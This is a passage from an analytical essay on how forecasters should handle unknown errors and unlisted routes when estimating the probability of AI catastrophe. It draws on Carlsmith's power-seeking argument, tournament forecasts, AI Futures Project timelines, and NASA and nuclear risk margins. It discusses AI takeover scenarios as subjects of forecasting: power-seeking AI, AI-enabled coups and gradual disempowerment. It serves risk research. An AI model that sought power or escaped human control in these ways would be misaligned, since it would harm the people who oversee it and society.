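Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists may have made a mistake, so their figure is really the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the argument is sound". Then:

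P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | not A) is the fallback probability to use if the argument turns out to be flawed. If there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure.

The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. One calculation used about 30 steps to put a collider's chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it was supposed to measure. Ord and colleagues add that the correction matters little when the model's figure is moderately high, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw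 and the same fallback, a model's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe would fall only to 4.995%.

Nobody should be 99.9% sure that a model of AI catastrophe is sound. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Someone who gave these probabilities of 90%, 80% and 97% would put P(A), the probability that the model is sound, at about 70%. The table applies that value to a model that estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe, using two different estimates of the chance of catastrophe if the model is unsound.

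| Fallback probability | Contribution if the argument is sound | Contribution if it is flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% × 5% = 3.5% | 30% × 1% = 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 15% | 70% × 5% = 3.5% | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | 8.0% |

Doubting the argument therefore lowers the estimate in one case and raises it in the other, and a fallback of 5% would leave it unchanged. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can raise or lower an estimate. It raises the estimate in their examples only because almost any fallback is higher than one in a billion. When the argument's estimate is 5%, the direction depends entirely on the fallback, which they consider the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The fallback has to come from outside the model, for instance from what other informed people believe.

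A forecaster using the formula can also count the residual twice. A missing route is one way for a model to be inadequate, so if she chose 15% partly because her list might be incomplete, she has already allowed for unlisted routes. Adding two points for them would count them again. She can avoid this by using the formula only for catastrophes that occur by a listed route, then adding the residual.

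### Averaging probabilities or odds

The formula is a weighted average of two probabilities. Some forecasters average odds instead, usually with a geometric mean. They convert each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), raise each to the power of its weight, multiply the results and convert back to a probability. For example, a model estimate of 5% and a fallback of 1% convert to odds of 0.0526 and 0.0101. Weights of 70% and 30% give combined odds of 0.0321, or a probability of 3.1%.

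| Model | Fallback | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The methods give similar results unless one of the probabilities is extreme. On the odds scale, going from 0.01% to 1% is about as large a change as going from 1% to 50%, because each multiplies the odds by about 100. A very confident sceptic therefore lowers the result a lot under the method that uses this scale. Averaging probabilities can't give less than 3.5%, because a 70% chance of a 5% risk contributes that much by itself.

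When a forecaster is unsure whether the argument is sound, the rules of probability require her to average the probabilities for the two cases, since exactly one of them is true. She has more choice when blending her number with a colleague's, because the two numbers are opinions rather than alternative states of the world. Averaging odds makes sense if the colleague has good evidence for saying 0.01%. If he has dismissed the subject, it gives him far too much influence, and if he says exactly zero, the blend is zero however little weight he gets. Dietrich and List's result also implies that if she averages odds separately for the listed routes, the unlisted routes and the total, the figures for the two sets of routes may not add up to the total.

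### The reduction hidden in Carlsmith's 5%

In 2021, Carlsmith gave two outside-view reasons to doubt his argument, without doing any of this arithmetic. The first is that specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. The second is that the people around him were selected for concern about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He said he had "hazily" included such doubts in his probabilities for the premises.

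His published figures therefore include a reduction of unknown size as well as the one or two points he reported adding for other power-seeking scenarios. The reduction could easily be larger than the addition. If his doubts led him to set each of the six premises a twentieth lower than he otherwise would have (40% instead of 42%, say), the product without them would have been 7.0% rather than 5.1%. That 1.9-point reduction would cancel nearly the whole addition. A reader who shares his doubts and lowers the 5% to reflect them would repeat his reduction.

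The first doubt, that specific visions of the future are usually wrong, also applies less to the residual than to the premises. If the doubt is right, AI probably won't take power by Carlsmith's six steps, but that is little evidence that nothing else will go badly. A forecaster who lowers the probability of the listed route should move some of it to safe futures and some to catastrophes that nobody has described. An outside-view reduction can therefore be a reason to increase the residual, but this is hard to do when the forecaster spreads the reduction over six premises without stating it separately.

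### Why he moved only somewhat

The superforecasters Good Judgment recruited to review the report ended up at 1%, while Carlsmith's estimate had by then risen above 10%. He wrote that he had moved towards them somewhat, but not heavily, and gave no new number. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He was even less inclined to defer on the last premise, since it is largely ethical.

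Carlsmith had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. How far this justifies a small change depends on how strongly he expected the superforecasters to give lower numbers than his. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters' numbers will be lower. If she would go up to 14% on learning that their numbers were similar or higher, she has to come down to 9% on learning that they were lower, because her possible future estimates must average 10% (20% × 14% + 80% × 9%). If she had thought the two results equally likely, she would have to come down to 6%. Carlsmith made the same argument without numbers. He thought he would have expected lower figures from the superforecasters, but he hadn't written down a forecast, so nobody can check how much he should have moved.

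He noticed a weakness in his reliance on their written arguments. Good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh considerations everyone knows about, and a written review may not show that skill. He did treat their numbers as evidence against his inside view, along with the fact that markets and academic economists mostly weren't expecting explosive growth from AI.

The superforecasters' tournament raised the same question of deference, since its experts and superforecasters also failed to persuade each other. One participant later disputed that the superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in depth, recalling hardly any debate in their own group. If so, the superforecasters' low estimates are mostly first impressions, and an outsider should give them less weight than estimates they still held after four months of debate.

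### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so part of the track record Carlsmith had found lacking could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what happened. The first three rows are benchmark tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

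| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is more accurate to count them as one piece of evidence, which favours the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent.

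The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were nearly equally accurate.

Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who habitually expects little change would score well on such questions, and would probably also give a low estimate for extinction by 2100, whether or not a low estimate is right. A good score would therefore be weak evidence for a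 low estimate even if the two were correlated. But the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

This removes one reason to defer to the superforecasters on long-run risk, but it doesn't show that the more worried experts are right. That superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks also does little to explain why they gave Carlsmith's argument such a low total probability. Faster progress mainly affects when powerful AI will arrive, whereas they doubted the later steps of the argument. A gold-level result in mathematics is little evidence about whether governments could contain an AI system that seeks power. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but even those results may not show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, because most of the tournament's forecasts of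 existential risk by that date were very low.

### Forecasts that show the adjustment

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, now work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. They publish their model's results and then explain how and why their own beliefs differ. Their forecasts are about timing, such as when AI will be able to take over all the programming at a leading company, so none of the adjustments below changes a probability of catastrophe.

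The milestones have slightly different definitions. An "automated coder" is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman coder", from the group's earlier model, is somewhat stronger. The table combines figures from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) with two that Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, published in August 2026.

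| Forecast | Model's result | Adjusted result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, early 2025: median date for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | Unknown mistakes in the model |
| Lifland, December 2025: median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes, possible shortage of data |
| Lifland, December 2025: chance that superintelligence follows within three years | 43% | 60% | The model omits automation of hardware and the wider economy |
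| Halstead, August 2026: chance of an automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | The model seemed too confident |
| Halstead, August 2026: the same by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | The model seemed too confident |

Lifland's third adjustment comes closest here to a residual. He raises the probability by 17 points, a factor of 1.4, to account for automation, a cause of fast progress that the model leaves out. He thought unknown mistakes would on balance mean slower progress than the model implies, but that the omitted automation mattered more.

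Halstead thought AI systems' growing skill at choosing research directions suggested an earlier date, but that unreliable judgement and poor alignment might hold back automated programming. He also moved the date later to allow for unknown unknowns. His two cuts match what the formula from *Probing the Improbable* gives if the model has an 80% chance of being sound and the fallbacks are 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2035. The AI Futures Project doesn't publish fallbacks, but a critic could dispute numbers like these much more easily than a general feeling that the model is too confident.

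In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median the same but widened the range around it. His intuition that the milestone was at most five years away and some private information were reasons for an earlier date, while caution was a reason for a later one. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

### When the unknown mistakes point the other way

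Lifland's first adjustment, which added one or two years for unknown mistakes, looked wise at the time but was too small. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast date for a superhuman coder moved 3.25 to 5 years later at the median settings. The old model had a bug, and the group hadn't noticed that the model assumed software improvements would never become harder to find.

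He then moved the new model's date later for the same reason, but because the group had tested this model better, he moved it less than he otherwise would have. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his adjusted median at mid-2030, earlier than the unadjusted model had given in December. Progress in AI programming had been faster than he and Kokotajlo expected. They also gave a little weight to an outside view, the predictions of AI company researchers they respect, who expected automated AI research even sooner than they did.

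In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) replaced the model's single method for setting the requirement for an automated coder with three. These extrapolated the length of programming tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The probability of reaching the milestone by any date is a weighted average of the three methods' probabilities, as in the formula above. Because the methods gave similar dates, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. His adjusted median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

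Agreement between methods is a good reason for confidence if the methods are independent. Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. But these three methods share the rest of the AI Futures model, including its account of how automation speeds up research, so a flaw there would affect all three. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

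The shared part of the model proved inaccurate within three months. On November 5, the research group METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%.

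The forecasters responded in part by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's whole human research staff, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. After making their own adjustments, the forecasters thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

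Selecting futures in this way keeps the model and assumes that a rare case has come true. A surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. If a forecaster had given the model an 80% chance of being sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance under a sound model and a 20% chance otherwise, she should now give it only a 44% chance of being sound:

P(A | surprise) = (80% × 4%) ÷ (80% × 4% + 20% × 20%) = 44%

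She would then need to give more weight to her fallback than to the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The size of the surprise depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the most important data in METR's report proprietary and redacted it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

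The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because it may depend on data that companies can collect only slowly. If he is right, the evidence should change the forecast for automated AI research much more than the forecast for AI that outperforms experts.

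A modeller who uses these dates to estimate the risk of catastrophe also has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow AI development down. The forecasts leave this out because, since August, the group has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. She would also do better to follow Kokotajlo's wider range from December 2025 than Lifland's later dates, because unknown mistakes can make the dates either too early or too late. The first ones made the model's dates too early and, if METR is right, the next ones made them too late.

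## Sizing a residual from the record of what earlier models missed

Lifland and his colleagues can correct their allowance for unknown mistakes because some of the dates they forecast arrive within a few years. Space engineers have had the same advantage for much longer, because there are enough rocket failures to count. If earlier risk models missed a fairly steady share of the failures that later happened, a forecaster could base a residual on that share instead of on judgement alone.

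### NASA's margin

To estimate the chance that a new spacecraft will kill its crew, engineers usually carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways the craft could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the results. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, asked how far such calculations fall short. Their answer, a set of suggested margins, comes largely from the second volume of the *NASA System Safety Handbook*, which Dezfuli, Benjamin and colleagues wrote. The central quantity is a multiplier:

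K = total risk when the system first operates ÷ risk from causes that people knew about and judged correctly

Benjamin and colleagues' most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. After the Columbia accident, analysts built a full risk model and used it to estimate how dangerous each earlier flight had been. Benjamin's team then took out what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to see what risk a careful assessment would have found beforehand. For the period just before Challenger's last flight, the full model's estimate was about five times as high as the estimate without those lessons.

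| Case | What they compared | K |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | Early failures from all causes and from known causes | 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | Early and mature failure rates, allowing a factor of 2 for better technology | 6 |
| Space Shuttle, 25th flight | Hindsight model with and without the lessons of two accidents | 5 |
| Nuclear reactors | Observed core meltdowns and a 1975 prediction | 4 to 10 |
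| Atlas rocket | As for Soyuz | 3 |
| US Army equipment | As for hydro-mechanical devices | 3 |
| Delta rocket | As for Soyuz | 1 |

Delta had almost no excess early risk because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches.

Benjamin and colleagues drew guidelines from these cases. The last column of the table below shows how the guidelines work for an agency that will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew.

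| Conditions | K | Share of risk missed | Highest acceptable calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 1 | 0% | 1 in 100 |
| New system, little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | 2 | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| New system, new technology, with either less time pressure or better safety management than in the next row | 3 | 67% | 1 in 300 |
| New system, new technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 5 | 80% | 1 in 500 |
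| The same under extreme time pressure, with safety well down the list | Up to 10 | Up to 90% | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose the engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 300 for a rushed project with a new kind of engine. That is a third of the 1 in 100 limit, but with a K of 5 the estimated total risk is 1 in 60, so the project has to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 500 before anyone flies.

Benjamin and colleagues chose a multiplier rather than a fixed amount because safety measures often protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began scanning the Shuttle in orbit for damage from insulating foam, and the scans could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. An organisation that reduces its known risks this way also reduces some unknown ones. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow fix for one known fault would not have this effect.

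### Two kinds of miss

The multiplier combines a correction for bias in the estimates of known risks with an allowance for routes missing from the list, and an AI forecaster needs to keep the two apart. Engineers already knew that the Shuttle's O-ring seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. The Shuttle's factor of five is therefore little evidence about missing routes, even though it is the best-documented number in the set.

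The rocket figures have a different weakness. Most of those rockets had no risk assessment, so there was no model to compare with the failures. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the missed risks from how quickly the failure rate fell as engineers fixed each problem. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. This is good evidence that people learn from failures, but weaker evidence about what a careful list of risks would have left out.

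The record of nuclear power comes closest to a measured residual. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk the study had covered. The accident at Three Mile Island grew serious mainly because of poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study had left out of the relevant estimate. Chernobyl resulted from operator errors that risk analyses of the time did not cover. The routes the study covered therefore produced about as many accidents as it predicted, and the routes it left out produced two more.

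The estimate that the residual is two-thirds of the total rests on three accidents, and a standard 95% confidence interval for two out of three runs from 9% to 99%. The prediction was also for American reactors, but two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators call uncertainty about what a model leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and they mostly decline to put a number on it. In *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes it from parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a model, and model uncertainty, which concerns the model's form. NRC staff explain that the size of completeness uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine because nobody has analysed the missing part.

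In *NUREG-1855* (2017), the NRC separates known gaps in a risk model from unknown ones. If a plant's owner knows that its model omits earthquakes, or accidents during reactor shutdown, the owner can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which assumes a pessimistic value for the missing item and checks whether it would matter. Neither method works for gaps nobody has noticed. For those, the NRC relies on other measures, such as safety margins, and its guidance also covers monitoring plants and correcting problems as they appear.

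Regulators can manage without a number because they are deciding what a plant must do. The NRC does set numerical limits for calculated risk, and would not normally consider, for example, a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year to the chance of core damage. But it also wants several barriers between the fuel and the public, and a strong containment building can hold back radiation even in an accident nobody foresaw. The federal rule *Defense in depth*, as it stood in May 2026, requires such layers of protection at commercial plants to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis.

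Someone publishing a probability of AI catastrophe can't make up for a missing term by adding a physical safety margin, such as a thicker wall, but she can use the bounding analysis for routes she can name. If she is confident that a gradual handover of power to machines adds at most 2 percentage points to her 9% estimate, she can publish a range of 9% to 11% for the routes she has considered. If her upper limit for that addition is 15 points, the route is too important to leave out of the model.

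### Why the multipliers don't transfer

If NASA's guidelines were applied to AI, it would fall in the last two rows, because the industry is commonly described as rushing development, using unfamiliar technology and scaling up designs beyond what their builders understand. The table applies three multipliers to Carlsmith's and Lifland's premise products. Simply multiplying Lifland's 30% would take it above 100%, so the table uses 1 − (1 − p)^K, which treats the missed risks as K − 1 further independent risks of the same size.

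| Product of the six premises | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5.1% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Lifland, 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

Carlsmith's addition is equivalent to a K of 1.2 to 1.4, less than NASA's guidelines suggest for a new system developed under the best conditions. There are several reasons not to conclude from this comparison that his addition is far too small.

Benjamin and colleagues limit their multipliers to full assessments whose results fit the record of similar systems in long use. They exclude analyses that knowingly neglect important sources of risk, as Carlsmith's does by deliberately leaving out misuse. There are also no similar systems to check his estimate against.

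The guidelines rest on few cases. Each row for a new system relies mainly on one or two rockets, while the conditions cover time pressure, priorities, management style and several features of the technology. Four launch systems are too few to show which of those conditions matter. The row with a K of 2 cites Delta, although the analysis found a K of about 1 for that rocket.

AI forecasters may also err in the opposite direction from shuttle engineers. A string of successful flights made the engineers overconfident, whereas many published AI estimates come from people who entered the field because they were worried about AI, as Carlsmith said of the people around him. If these forecasters overestimate the risk from the routes they list, a multiplier derived from the engineers' estimates would make the error worse.

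AI's own record can't yet supply a replacement. Suppose a model puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% a year. The chance of five years without one is 99.5% if the model is complete, and 95% if the true risk is ten times higher. Surviving those years therefore barely favours the model's estimate over the higher one, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to record it.

The list of conditions does carry over. A forecaster who expects AI companies to race one another has reason to think that any model misses more than it would in a slower, more careful industry, but she still has to decide how much more.

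### Checklists and an unsized buffer

Recent work on AI risk assessment has adopted the engineers' methods more readily than their margins. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to shrink the residual with something like a very large checklist. Its four main headings are what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Below these are four more levels of detail, down to individual hazards.

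Assessors take one item at a time and suppose it reaches the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. They might ask what harm would become possible if a system grew much better at planning but gained no new access to the outside world. This can expose a route that everyone knew enough to foresee but nobody had written down. The checklist's hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are assessing.

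Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They recommend including "ample buffer" in the assessed risk for risks that nobody foresees or understands, but they don't say how large it should be. The size would matter even though they sort risks into broad bands. With tenfold bands, an addition like Carlsmith's would rarely move a risk into a higher band, but on the same assumptions, multiplying by NASA's typical factor of 5 would move it about 70% of the time.

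Scenario-based methods make no allowance for catastrophe routes outside the scenarios they model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the modellers choose representative scenarios, ask experts about each step, and run simulations to get a range of results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to hacking. The width of the range reflects uncertainty about the numbers in the chosen scenarios, so even a wide range does not account for the scenarios left out.

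Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss such methods and concluded that many of the methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but much less useful for showing that a system's risk is below a legal limit. They also found no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats comprehensive risk models as a central challenge.

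Jackson and colleagues favour running several models with different assumptions, and would place more confidence in results on which the models agree. This helps little in sizing a residual, because models drawn from the same debates can all omit the same route.

A company could test its foresight on ordinary harms. Before releasing a system, it could publish a list of the ways the system might cause damage, then check a year later how many recorded incidents had a cause on the list. If 12 out of 60 did not, the list missed 20% of incidents. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident reports are selective and often don't show what part AI played. The 20% wouldn't carry over directly to existential catastrophe, but a company that kept missing half of its ordinary incidents would have little reason to trust its list of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

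### Routes named since 2014

Besides failures, the dates when scenarios became prominent also show what earlier lists left out. Clarke and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all the AI risk scenarios under discussion, apart from superintelligence, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Respondents to their survey gave superintelligence, on average, no more than 18% of the risk. A list containing only that scenario would therefore have left out more than four-fifths of the risk these researchers later saw, which is equivalent to a K of at least 5.5.

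The resemblance to NASA's typical figure is a coincidence, and 5.5 is too high for a residual. People had thought about war and misuse long before those scenarios became prominent in AI research. As Clarke and colleagues point out, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularised the superintelligence scenario, also describes many others.

New routes can also replace old ones in people's estimates. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Suppose a researcher once put 10% on superintelligence and nothing on other routes, and now puts 2% on superintelligence and 8% on other routes. Her old list missed 80% of the risk she now sees, but her total is still 10%. Multiplying the old total by five to correct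 for the missing routes would have given 50%.

Since the survey, researchers have argued in detail for further routes. Two of the best known, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, received extended treatments in 2025. The table compares these two, and the AI-driven nuclear war that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, with the entries on the 2020 list.

| Route | Closest entry in 2020 | Where its probability should come from |
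|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to seize a country and keeps power permanently | Misuse | Misuse |
| Rivalry over AI leads to nuclear war before very powerful systems exist | War | War |
| People and institutions gradually hand over influence to AI and can't recover it | Easy-to-measure goals | Partly that entry, partly "other" |

Coups and nuclear war are more specific versions of old entries, but gradual disempowerment is partly new. The 2020 entry concerned AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, whereas people could also lose their influence to systems that do exactly what each user asks, because governments and companies no longer need human workers. Carlsmith, by contrast, excludes coups because he counts them as misuse, and gradual disempowerment falls outside his question unless the systems involved seek power.

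The broad headings from 2020 have held up fairly well in these examples. That is some reason to think the residual for a similar list is now smaller than a K of 5 would suggest. But three examples are too few to represent the field, and broad headings are easy to defend in hindsight. Dung's objection to complete lists implies that a respondent who pictured only terrorists under "misuse" gave no weight to a coup.

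A repeat of the 2020 survey would be a better test. Its designers could list the old and new scenarios separately, then add up the probability given to routes that fit none of the old headings. If the total came to 40%, the original 20% for "other" would look too low. This would still only compare one set of opinions with another, because a new paper doesn't prove that the danger was there, as a meltdown does.

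### Moving probability out of "other"

When someone names a new route, forecasters who already had a residual should usually not add the route's full probability to their total. For example, the forecaster from the first section gives 9% to the routes on her list and 3% to everything else. She then reads a detailed argument for gradual disempowerment and has to update her figures.

| What she concludes | Listed routes | Other | Total |
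|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| The route was 2 points of her "other", and still deserves 2 | 11% | 1% | 12% |
| The route was 2 points of her "other", but deserves 4 | 13% | 1% | 14% |
| The route was already part of a listed entry, at the right probability | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| She adds 2 points for it and forgets to reduce "other" | 11% | 3% | 14% |

The third and fifth rows give the same total, but only the third has a reason behind it. A forecaster who repeats the fifth row's mistake with every new paper will grow steadily more pessimistic without learning anything. A detailed description can raise an estimate by itself, as it did for the Stanford doctors, so she should ask what in the argument justifies the extra 2 points.

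The second row assumes that she already had the route in mind. If it surprises her, the change in her total depends on how many such surprises she expected. Suppose she had thought there was an even chance that researchers would name a serious new route within five years, and that this would raise her total to 14%. Her total should then fall to 10% if five years pass without one, since the two results must average 12%. If she had been certain that they would find a route of about this size, its discovery would not change her total. She should raise her total when researchers find new routes faster than she expected, or when the routes prove more dangerous than she expected, and lower it when a serious search finds little.

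A forecaster who uses a multiplier also has to lower it when she moves probability from "other" to the list. Moving 2 points reduces her multiplier from 1.33 to 1.09. If she keeps the old one, her new list total of 11% will give an overall risk of 14.7% instead of 12%. NASA's margins shrink in a similar way. In the data Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total risk of a new rocket also roughly halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found the cause of each failure and fixed it. Naming a route to an AI catastrophe, however, just moves its probability onto the list, and the total falls only if someone then makes the route less likely.
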